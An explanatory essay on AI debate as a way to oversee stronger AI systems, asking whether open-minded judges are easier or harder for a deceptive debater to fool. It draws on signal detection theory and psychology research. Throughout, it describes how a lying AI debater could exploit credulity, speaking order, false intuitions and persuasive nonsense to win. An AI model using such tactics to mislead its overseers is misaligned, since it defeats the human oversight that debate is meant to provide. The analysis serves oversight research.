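# Are open-minded judges easier or harder for a deceptive AI debater to fool?

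## What does a debate judge do, and what is open-mindedness?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which answer is right. The hope is that the debater with the true answer has the easier job, because it can point out what is wrong with the false one. But the judge has to notice when it has done so, so much depends on how the judge responds when an argument goes against something they already think.

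*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) gives an example of a claim that people struggle to assess: homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks do. Suppose the claim is true but a judge doubts it, perhaps because she has long believed that any mask will do. One AI argues honestly for the claim, and the other argues against it and tries to win. The judge is willing to reconsider, so the honest debater's evidence persuades her. The deceptive debater then replies with a plausible story about why that evidence does not apply to ordinary masks in ordinary use, and the same willingness leads her to doubt the claim again. Neither the evidence nor the reply would have moved a more stubborn judge.

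Whether an open-minded judge is easier or harder to fool depends on what the judge has to do and on which of several different traits we mean by "open-minded".

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, describes the game. Two AI agents see a question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning. The judge needs an instruction in plain language, and the paper suggests that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing".

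The judge's verdicts also train the agents, pushing each one towards whatever wins debates. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict human verdicts and using it to decide most of the debates. If human judges fall for a certain kind of misleading argument, training will favour that kind of argument, and the model will probably repeat their mistakes.

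Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical matter, to be settled for each kind of question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published later the same year (2018), describes debate as one of several approaches to aligning AI. It questions whether the claim holds outside domains where people can easily check the facts, and whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

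Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans towards Alice. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge leans towards Bob again. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

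This requires the judge to change their mind a good deal. A judge who settled on Bali at the outset would have been right only by luck, and one who stopped listening after the remark about the passport would have been wrong. But Irving and colleagues count it as a failure of the method if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, and they suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points to see whether it settles. So the game needs a judge who changes their mind while there is something left to learn and then stops, which is a more specific requirement than open-mindedness.

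In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that two well-trained agents would both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Most experiments use a harsher version, in which the researchers assign one agent the true answer and the other a false one, so one debater has to try to deceive the judge. If the honest debater always wins in this version, an agent that plays to win should end up honest.

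### A judge who knows less

The judge in a debate is weaker than the debaters because the purpose of debate is to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A debater may reason better than the judge, or it may know more. A gap in reasoning was hard to create in 2018, when AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed creating a gap in knowledge by letting the debaters see something that the judge cannot.

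"AI safety via debate" describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the six pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one honest and one lying agent, both of which could see the whole image, each declared a digit and then took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge sided with the honest agent on 88.9% of the images. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake any, which is a large restriction on a liar. The judge also had no prior opinion about any particular image.

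There is also a theoretical argument for why a weak judge might be enough. Replace the human with a rule, *H*, that takes in a question and some statements and returns yes or no after a modest amount of computation. If one agent offers a statement *x* and the judge checks it, the judge can settle any question whose answer is easy to verify once somebody supplies the evidence. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP. Now let a second agent reply with *y*. The first agent wins if

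∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement *x* about the question *q* that survives every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With perfect play, and a number of turns that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, the same simple judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and, as far as anyone knows, is far larger. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach it. What it does bring out is how little the judge must do: apply the rule correctly to what is in front of them.

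People do not reliably do that. They show *belief bias*, rating an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply will help if a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. They think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, which humans may or may not meet. Among other things, they suggest finding the people who judge better and giving them more weight, citing a 1997 study by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who could partly predict people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Open-mindedness was therefore one of the qualities to look for in a judge from the beginning, because it was associated with judging arguments on their merits.

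### Consultancy, the protocol with one voice

To find out whether the second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI adviser. The researchers assign the adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is correct half the time. The judge does not know whether it is correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how human biases affect the oversight of AI, traces the name "consultancy" to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. *Confirmation bias* also describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and so became less accurate.

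Rahman and colleagues ran both protocols with human judges on claims about COVID-19, using GPT-4o as debater and adviser. In debate, the two AIs and the judge took turns for three rounds, and the judge could question either side. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser over three rounds. Under both protocols, the judges first recorded whether they thought the claim was true or false and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. At the end, they recorded both again and gave written reasons.

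In these records, being willing to change their answer helped some judges and hurt others. In the consultancy sessions where the judge's first answer was wrong and the adviser argued against it, about 75% of judges finished with the right answer. Where the first answer was right and the adviser argued against it, about half finished with the wrong one. Judges could not tell beforehand which kind of adviser they had, so a general policy of changing their answer or of keeping it would not have served them well.

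### Actively open-minded thinking

The form of open-mindedness that psychologists have studied most is *actively open-minded thinking* (AOT), the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view before reaching a conclusion. The psychologist Jonathan Baron named it in the 1980s, and Stanovich and West produced the first widely used questionnaire for it in 1997.

Stanovich and Toplak (2023) describe how the questionnaire later changed in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. The 1997 version covered reflectiveness versus impulsiveness, the wish to act for good reasons, tolerance of ambiguity, and seeking evidence that might count against one's beliefs. It also borrowed items from existing scales for dogmatism and other related traits. By 2007 it had grown to 41 items, and Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge that it had become a mix of different concepts. A 30-item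 version followed, and in 2023 they recommended a 13-item version. Respondents rate each item on a six-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", with no neutral option. For example, disagreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" earns a higher score.

Older versions of the AOT scale contained statements about what one should do with "beliefs" that conflict with the evidence, and scores on some of them correlated very strongly with lack of religion. Stanovich and Toplak came to suspect that the word "belief" was responsible. A devout reader may well take it to mean belief in God, while a secular reader can think of a belief they could easily give up, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter. They imagine asking a secular respondent who has just agreed that beliefs should follow evidence whether she would revise her view that voting against Trump in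 2020 was a good thing. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between AOT scores and religious belief weakened from −.42 to −.20. The 2023 version uses "opinion" throughout. The scale is still an imperfect guide for choosing debate judges, because respondents can think of any opinion they like, while a judge has to deal with the one under attack.

### Humility, Openness, enjoyment and curiosity

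*Intellectual humility* is the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking respondents how much each of six statements sounded like them, including "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong". Humility overlaps with AOT but requires less, since a person can accept that they may be mistaken and do nothing about it. They can also give that possibility so much weight that they defer to whoever spoke last.

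The Big Five personality trait *Openness* covers curiosity, imagination and interest in ideas. Hubeny and colleagues measured it with a general 30-item personality questionnaire on which people rate themselves. A typical Openness item from another well-known inventory is "I enjoy working on 'mind-twister'-type puzzles". Someone who loves puzzles may still never give up an opinion. Stanovich and Toplak included items of this kind in their early actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale but later removed them because they were more closely related to *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

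Need for cognition is the tendency to engage in effortful thought and to enjoy it. It also has its own self-report scale. Pennycook and Rand, two psychologists who study why people believe false claims, distinguish it from open-mindedness in *Who falls for fake news?* because enjoying thought is different from checking claims. A person can reject a bad claim quickly and with little effort, or accept one and then think about it at length. Pennycook and Rand also note that the scale has a weakness, since unreflective people may not reflect enough to notice that they are unreflective.

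*Science curiosity* is an appetite for scientific information. Researchers present its scale as a marketing survey so that respondents do not feel they ought to look curious. *CRISPR is easy*, a study of what viewers learned about gene editing from a television comedy show, used one question from the scale. Participants rated their interest in a list of topics from "not at all interested" to "very interested", with "scientific research and discoveries" placed among distractions like "entertainment and celebrities". *Fostering inclusive science media* describes a fuller version that also covers the news people follow, the conversations they have and the books they have read. This version comes closer to measuring habits than the other questionnaires do, though it still relies on respondents' own reports.

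### Two opposite things with the same name

One common measure in this field, the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, uses short problems rather than self-description. Each problem has an answer that comes to mind at once and is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. In one sample that Pennycook and Rand cite, 65% gave the intuitive answer. Almost anyone can do the arithmetic, so researchers usually take the test to measure whether people stop to check. Scores also depend partly on skill with numbers, so Hubeny and colleagues supplemented the original three problems with four that need no calculation.

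Pennycook and Rand use this test to separate two kinds of open-mindedness that people don't usually distinguish. *Reflective open-mindedness* is the tendency to deliberate and to question one's own intuitions. *Reflexive open-mindedness* is the tendency "to unthinkingly accept incoming information as being valid and true", which is close to what most people call gullibility. Both make a person open to new claims, but only a reflective person examines a claim before accepting it.

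Pennycook and Rand report that reflective open-mindedness, the willingness to question one's own views, is "strongly negatively correlated" with reflexive open-mindedness, the tendency to be easily taken in by other people's views. They rely on a 2015 paper by Baron and colleagues for this claim. If it is right, a judge chosen for the reflective kind would tend to have less of the reflexive kind, and the worry about open-minded judges may owe a good deal to the ambiguity of the word "open-minded".

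Pennycook and Rand treat poor performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test as the mark of reflexive open-mindedness, and AOT as the reflective kind, so the correlation seems to mean only that people who go with the first answer to a trick question also tend to score low on AOT. This makes the finding less decisive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the tempting answer about the bat and the ball comes from the test-taker's own head. Accepting it is not quite the same as accepting a stranger's claim, so we would need separate evidence that people who do one tend to do the other. Second, nobody argues with a test-taker who stops to check and finds that 10 cents is wrong, whereas a judge who stops to check a claim in a debate keeps hearing from a debater who is trying to make the check come out wrong.

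### What an AOT score records

AOT scales collect people's opinions about good reasoning, in some versions deliberately. According to *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, Baron designed his short form to assess people's beliefs about good thinking, on the theory that these beliefs affect how they think. A ten-item version in *Cognitive styles and psi*, a study of people who research the paranormal, includes the statement "Willingness to be convinced by opposing arguments is a sign of good character". A person can sincerely agree with this without ever having been convinced by an opposing argument.

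The opinions do predict performance. Stanovich and Toplak report that their 30-item scale correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, and that for 17 of them it improved on the prediction from cognitive ability alone. The scale therefore measures more than good intentions. Yet in what they call a paradox, they have repeatedly failed to find that high scorers are less biased towards their own side of an argument, even though AOT is supposed to consist in avoiding that bias.

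Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, object in principle to measuring open-mindedness by self-report. Few people want to describe themselves as closed-minded or arrogant, and it is odd to rely on people's insight into their own thinking to find out whether they can step outside it. They instead asked 600 people on opposite sides of disputes over veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit to write arguments for their own position and for the opposing one. Others then rated the arguments without knowing which side the writer was on. A writer passed if people who held the opposing view agreed with the imitation at least as much as with arguments written by people who shared their view. The task measures behaviour, and the skill would certainly be useful to a debate judge. But writing a good argument for the other side shows that a person understands it, and someone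 can do that without changing their mind.

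## How could open-mindedness both protect and expose a judge?

A judge who accepts a false claim may be bad at telling true claims from false ones, or she may accept most of what she hears. Open-mindedness could plausibly reduce the first weakness and worsen the second. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of both.

### Telling claims apart and accepting them

Suppose a judge hears many claims and calls each one true or false. Her *hit rate*, H, is the share of true claims she calls true. Her *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the share of false claims she calls true. The theory assumes that she forms an impression of how true each claim is, which we can picture as a number on a scale. True claims score higher on average, but the impressions vary, so some false claims seem truer than some true ones. She calls a claim true when her impression of it exceeds a threshold.

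Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for her ability and her threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Truth sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by true and false claims. If d′ is 0, the judge cannot tell them apart. The acceptance threshold, c, is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages. She leans towards accepting claims if c is negative and towards rejecting them if it is positive.

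Hubeny and colleagues calculated both measures for people who judged 80 political headlines, half of them true. On average, participants accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, and their mean d′ was 0.52. Another group judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines and accepted 66% of the true ones and 24% of the false ones, with a mean d′ of 1.21.

A plain accuracy score combines the two measures, so it can fall even when a judge is no easier to fool. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully another AI had supposedly checked them. The models were right 80% of the time with no account and 70% of the time with the most detailed accounts. Accuracy fell because the share of correct recommendations that they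 wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%. They caught nearly every error throughout, and their d′ did not fall, so they had become more suspicious without becoming worse at spotting errors. However, the models could always see the review that exposed each error, so the experiment did not test a deceiver who hides the evidence.

The distinction also matters for improving judges. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Telling a debate judge to be more sceptical might likewise make the judge accept fewer claims without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

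### Two judges with the same ability

A trusting judge might accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while a wary judge might accept 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. For the trusting judge, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is about 1.10 and c is about −0.29. For the wary judge, d′ is also about 1.10, but c is about +0.29. The two judges are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the trusting judge accepts twice as many false claims.

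In consultancy, whether the trusting or the wary judge does better depends on how often the adviser lies. When the adviser is honest, the trusting judge is right 80% of the time and the wary judge 60%. When the adviser is lying, the trusting judge is right 60% of the time and the wary judge 80%. If the adviser lies half the time, both judges average 70%. If the adviser lies nine times out of ten, the trusting judge is right 62% of the time and the wary judge 78%. An experiment that assigns advisers a false answer exactly half the time can therefore make credulity look harmless, even though it lowers accuracy against an adviser who usually lies.

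Now let each judge hear two opposed claims, one true and one false, and choose the one that seems truer. She no longer needs a threshold, because she is comparing the claims with each other. The difference between her two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, since the variation in both impressions contributes to it. She is right whenever the difference favours the true claim, which happens with probability

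Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 1.10, the answer is about 78% for both judges.

We can see why credulity cancels out by considering how each judge would assess the two claims separately. The trusting judge would accept both claims 32% of the time (0.80 × 0.40) and reject both 12% of the time. The wary judge would accept both 12% of the time and reject both 32% of the time. Each judge would accept only the true claim in 48% of contests and only the false one in 8%. In the remaining 44%, the trusting judge mostly thinks that both sides sound right, and the wary judge mostly thinks that neither does. Each judge then has to decide which side sounds better.

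This benefit comes from hearing both sides, whether or not they answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a protocol that runs separate consultancies, one for each answer, and averages the judge's scores. In theory, this corrects for a judge who always scores too high or too low. Another version gives the judge both sets of speeches together. Comparing it with a real debate shows how much the debaters' replies add.

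Experiments with people give a rough check on the arithmetic. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges about short stories that only the debaters and consultants could read. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time, and the judges' overall accuracy in consultancy was 74%. If half the consultants were honest, the judges would have believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. Those two rates imply a d′ of about 1.43, which predicts 84% accuracy when judges hear both sides, matching the 84% measured in the human debates.

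The match may be luck, because the same calculation fails for AI debaters. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 74% of the time if it argued for the correct answer and 87% if it argued for the wrong one. From these figures, the calculation predicts 89% accuracy in debate, but actual accuracy was 78%. GPT-4 was bad at lying in consultancy, so judges caught it easily, and it was also bad at answering its opponent in debate. A judge's d′ depends on who is arguing and how, so a figure from one protocol may not apply to another.

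### When credulity stops cancelling out

The 78% depends on several assumptions, including that impressions of true claims vary as much as impressions of false ones. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this one particularly doubtful, and a task with only "true" and "false" as answers cannot test it. Suppose that impressions of true claims vary one and a half times as much and average 1.5 units higher. With a low threshold, a judge might accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 1.08. If she raises her threshold until she accepts only 20% of false claims, she will still accept 67% of true ones, and her d′ will rise to 1.28. She has become more cautious, but the formula makes her look more discerning. Researchers studying open-minded people could likewise mistake caution for discernment.

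The calculation also treats the judge's two impressions as independent. In a debate, the claims usually concern the same facts, so whatever makes one look stronger may make the other look weaker. In the extreme case, the second claim only mirrors the first and adds no information, and accuracy falls from 78% to 71%. That is the best a judge with this d′ could do after hearing a single claim that was equally likely to be true or false. But if the two impressions tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because the judge is in a generous mood, much of the variation cancels out when the judge compares them. With a correlation of 0.5, accuracy rises to 86%. The judge's threshold doesn't affect accuracy in any of these cases.

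Credulity becomes relevant again if the judge can abstain. Suppose she can declare the question unproven whenever neither claim seems true by itself. The trusting judge would do so in 12% of contests and the wary judge in 32%. Credulity would then affect how often a debate produces a verdict, and whether an extra verdict is worth having would depend on how harmful a mistake would be.

Order is a more serious problem for debate. So far we have assumed that both judges give the two claims equal credit, but a credulous person may give extra credit to whatever she has just heard. If speaking last is worth half a standard deviation, the judge is right 87% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and only 66% when the liar does. Choosing the last speaker at random would bring the average to about 77%, but the liar would still win about a third of the debates when it spoke last. Michael and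 colleagues found that in 8% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had changed her mind and ended the debate at once, so nobody could answer the argument that had persuaded her.

The result also fails if the judge favours one of the answers before she hears any arguments. Hubeny and colleagues measured myside bias as the gap between a person's thresholds for claims that suit their views and claims that do not. The average gap was 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines. If people with those average scores carried the same bias into a choice between two opposed political claims, they would be right about 80% of the time when the truth suited them and 46% when it did not. On vaccines, the figures would be about 93% and 59%. A second debater therefore corrects much less for a judge's bias towards her own side than for her general credulity.

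### Starting with an opinion and changing it

A judge with an opinion has to decide how far to let the arguments move her. The following model is illustrative and has not been fitted to data, though researchers use a similar equation to describe how language models update. It expresses her belief as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Log-odds of 0 mean that she is undecided, +1 that she gives the true answer a 73% chance, and −1 that she gives it a 27% chance.

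Let L₀ be the judge's log-odds for the true answer before the debate. Let D be the honest side's perceived advantage, which is how much stronger the honest debater's case seems to her. D is negative when the deceptive debater seems to have the better case. After the debate, her log-odds are

L₁ = L₀ + λD.

Here λ is her responsiveness, or how far her belief moves for a given perceived strength of argument. A stubborn judge has a small λ. Because D varies from one debate to another, the model treats it as normally distributed. Its mean, δ, shows which side the arguments favour on average, as this judge perceives them, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how much that varies.

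She gives the right verdict when L₁ is above zero, which happens with probability

Φ((δ + L₀/λ)/σ).

If she starts undecided, L₀ is zero and the formula reduces to Φ(δ/σ). Her responsiveness then affects how confident she ends up but not which side she chooses. The two-judge example fits this case, with δ equal to d′ and σ equal to √2. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues also came close to it. They knew nothing about the stories, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a debate judge should be easy or hard to move.

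Responsiveness matters a lot for judges with an opinion. The table shows the chance of a correct verdict as λ rises from 0.5 to 2, with σ held at 1.

| Average advantage of the honest side (δ) | Judge's starting log-odds for the truth (L₀) | Stubborn judge (λ = 0.5) | Responsive judge (λ = 2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| +0.5 | +1 | 99% | 84% |
| +0.5 | −1 | 7% | 50% |
| −0.5 | +1 | 93% | 50% |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1% | 16% |

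Raising responsiveness always helps the judge who starts wrong and hurts the judge who starts right, even when the arguments favour the liar, because a more responsive judge relies less on her starting opinion and more on the arguments. If λ grew without limit, only the arguments would matter, and both judges would be right 69% of the time when δ is +0.5 and 31% of the time when it is −0.5.

Whether more responsiveness improves average accuracy depends on how many judges start right. When δ is +0.5, raising responsiveness from 0.5 to 2 raises accuracy by 43 percentage points for judges who start wrong and lowers it by 15 points for those who start right. Average accuracy improves unless more than about 74% of judges start right. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, 63% of the judges' first answers were right, so under the model, more responsiveness would improve average accuracy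 in a group like that. When δ is −0.5, the same increase in responsiveness raises accuracy by 15 points for judges who start wrong and lowers it by 43 points for the rest, so average accuracy would improve only if more than about 74% of judges started wrong.

Suppose the judge's starting opinions are as reliable as she thinks they are, so that she is right 73% of the time when she gives an answer a 73% chance. If δ is positive, she does best with λ = 2δ/σ², which is 1 in this example. She should move further when the arguments are a better guide to the truth, and less far when their apparent strength varies a lot for other reasons. Halving or doubling λ from this value lowers her accuracy only slightly, from about 77% to 74% when λ is 0.5 and to 75% when it is 2.

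Better scrutiny would help her more, because noticing more of the flaws in the false case would increase the honest side's average advantage, δ. Doubling δ to 1 while keeping λ at 1 raises her accuracy from 77% to 85%. A larger δ helps whether she starts right or wrong, whereas greater responsiveness cannot help in both cases. But scrutiny that only made her impressions more consistent would lower σ without raising δ. This could hurt a stubborn judge who starts wrong, since she sometimes reaches the truth only because an honest argument strikes her as unusually strong.

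If δ is −0.5, the same well-calibrated judge is right about 68% of the time when λ is 0.5 and 41% of the time when λ is 2. She would be right 73% of the time if she ignored the debate and kept her original opinion. Stubbornness protects her here because the arguments, as she perceives them, are worse than no information.

### Which quantities does open-mindedness change?

The different traits that people call open-mindedness could affect different terms in these formulas. Reflexive open-mindedness is a low acceptance threshold, so it should do the most damage in consultancy or in a debate where the liar speaks last. With AOT, the willingness to weigh opposing evidence seems to correspond to a higher λ, but the habit of looking for that evidence might raise δ. Hubeny and colleagues did find higher truth sensitivity in people with higher AOT scores, though their participants judged single claims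 without anyone arguing with them.

Intellectual humility might work by bringing L₀ closer to zero, since a humble judge holds her first opinion less firmly. L₀ appears in the formula only as L₀/λ, so halving the strength of her first opinion has the same effect on her verdicts as doubling her responsiveness, λ. A humble judge whose first opinion is right is easier to talk out of it, even if she gives each argument no more weight than other judges do.

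The other open question is whether a skilled deceiver can make δ negative. Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie means, in effect, that δ is positive when both debaters play well. But δ depends on how strong the arguments seem to the judge, so either debater can shift it by presenting its arguments better, and training would reward a deceptive debater for lowering it.

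δ is difficult to measure directly. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a related quantity, the *agent score difference*. It is the log of the probability a judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, minus the log of the probability she gives the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that. If she would give 0.8 to the true answer in the first case and 0.6 to the false answer in the second, the difference is about 0.29. In consultancy, both probabilities can be high because they come from separate conversations. When identical debaters argue at the same time, the judge sees the same debate in both cases, so the probabilities must add to one. The agent score difference is then her final log-odds for the truth, or L₁. A good score could therefore come from strong honest arguments or from a judge who already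 knew the answer.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, with one small language model as the judge. The truth had a larger advantage when the debating AIs were more persuasive. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also reports that in simulated debates, judges performed better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' performance stayed level. These results are encouraging, but in maths a judge can often check a step herself, and we can learn little about a liar who is much more skilled than its opponent from debates in which both sides are stronger.

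Judges' mistakes suggest how δ could turn negative. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) attributes most wrong verdicts in its debates to the honest debater, who often failed to choose a decisive quotation. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had missed important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, and that the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's in 29%. More capable honest debaters should miss less evidence, but more capable deceptive debaters should also be better at finding out what a judge is inclined to believe. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

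## Do open-minded people see through impressive nonsense?

A deceptive debater without a good argument may still fool a judge with sentences that merely sound deep or technical. Psychologists have shown people meaningless sentences to study who finds substance in them.

They call such sentences *bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk meant to impress and produced without concern for the truth. Frankfurt distinguished it from lying, because a liar has to think he knows the truth. An AI debater whose training rewards whatever persuades the judge can be described as either a bullshitter or a liar.

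### Sentences made at random

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took ten sentences from two websites that string impressive words together at random. One site uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on alternative medicine, and the other a list of New Age vocabulary. A typical sentence is "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." Its correct grammar makes it seem meaningful.

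The researchers told participants that the study was about how people experience the profound, but not that a computer had produced the sentences. Participants thought about what each sentence might mean and rated it from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). A person's average rating is their *bullshit receptivity*.

In Study 1, 279 Canadian students gave an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and more than a quarter of them averaged above 3. Receptivity correlated at −.33 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and at −.37 with scores on a vocabulary test, used as a measure of verbal intelligence. More reflective students were less impressed, but reflection accounted for only about 11% of the variation in ratings. The vocabulary result also suggests that some of the protection comes from knowledge, since a person who knows what the words mean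 can more easily notice that they don't fit together.

Study 2 added ten of Chopra's actual tweets, chosen for their vagueness. The 187 American participants rated the tweets much as they rated the random sentences (a correlation of .88). People who said they trusted their intuition tended to give the nonsense higher ratings (a correlation of .30). Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought, had a correlation of only −.13 with the ratings, which could be due to chance.

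### Generous raters and poor detectors

Pennycook and colleagues suggest two reasons why someone might find nonsense profound. First, she may have an excessively "open" mind and find depth in almost anything. They draw here on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people must believe a statement to understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. Second, she may not notice that a sentence is vague, and assume that whatever she can't grasp must be deep. In signal detection theory, the first is a low threshold and the second is low sensitivity. Both raise a person's receptivity score, so we can't tell from the score which one is responsible.

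The later studies therefore included meaningful sentences. In Study 3, 114 people also rated motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane facts, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". In Study 4, 232 people rated ten nonsense sentences and ten quotations. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating for nonsense from their average for quotations and called the difference *bullshit sensitivity*. Someone who rates nonsense 3 and quotations 4 has the same sensitivity as someone who rates them 1 and 2, although the first person is far more receptive to nonsense.

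People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the quotations highly, with correlations of .38 in Study 3 and .43 in Study 4, so receptivity is partly a general tendency to give high ratings. In Study 3, 22 people gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane facts. They also found the nonsense more profound than other participants did, and they did worse on reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers.

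It is less clear whether reflective people are better at telling nonsense from real depth. In the study with the largest sample, *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* (2018), Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues asked 1,015 Swedes to rate how meaningful seven nonsense sentences and seven real ones were. The table shows how performance on reasoning tests correlated with the ratings.

| Study | Participants | Rating of nonsense | Rating of real quotations | Difference (sensitivity) |
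|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 3 | 114 | −.33 | −.12 | +.23 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 4 | 232 | −.21 | −.14 | +.10 |
| Erlandsson and colleagues | 1,015 | −.35 | +.16 | +.42 |

In Study 4, good reasoners gave lower ratings to both the nonsense and the real sentences, which looks more like general caution than discernment. The correlation of .10 between reasoning and sensitivity could be due to chance, though it rose to .19 when the researchers left out everyone who knew who Chopra was. The Swedish result is much more convincing because reflective Swedes rated the nonsense lower and the real sentences higher, and caution alone could not produce both effects.

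Effort may explain part of this relationship. Swedes who spent longer on the survey were better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart and scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Adjusting for time spent, using the published correlations, reduces the .42 to about .33.

None of this measures open-mindedness directly. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflexive open-mindedness makes people more receptive to nonsense and that reflective open-mindedness protects them, but they did not measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Study 4 included a short personality questionnaire that covered Openness, but the paper does not report the results.

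### From intellect to seeing patterns that are not there

Some psychologists treat Openness as part of a range of traits. Intelligence is at one end, followed by intellect (roughly, an interest in ideas), then imagination and a love of art. At the other end is *apophenia*, the tendency to see patterns or causal connections that are not there, such as believing that an object brings good luck. Finding depth in a random sentence looks like apophenia. If so, some kinds of openness might make a person easier to impress.

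Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues (2018), in *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, tested this in two studies with 297 students, 140 in Australia and 157 in Canada. They replaced the original rating scale by asking students whether they agreed or disagreed that each sentence was profound, and calculated d′ and a measure of bias from the answers. On the original scale, sensitivity is the rating for quotations minus the rating for nonsense. Someone who gives nonsense a 2 and quotations a 5 therefore scores 3, even though she thinks the nonsense is somewhat profound, while someone who correctly gives nonsense a 1 but gives quotations only a 2 scores 1.

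The students found the task difficult. The Australians called 84% of the real quotations profound, but also 61% of the nonsense. For the Canadians, the figures were 77% and 62%. The average d′ was 0.73 in Australia and 0.44 in Canada. Students with those scores would pick a real quotation over a nonsense one about 70% and 62% of the time, according to the formula for choosing between two claims, Φ(d′/√2).

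Students who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were somewhat better at telling the sentences apart, with correlations of .19 in Australia and .27 in Canada. They were no more or less inclined to call sentences profound in general. By a rough estimate, a Canadian student whose reflection score is one standard deviation above average would pick the real quotation out of a pair about 67% of the time, against 57% for a student one standard deviation below average.

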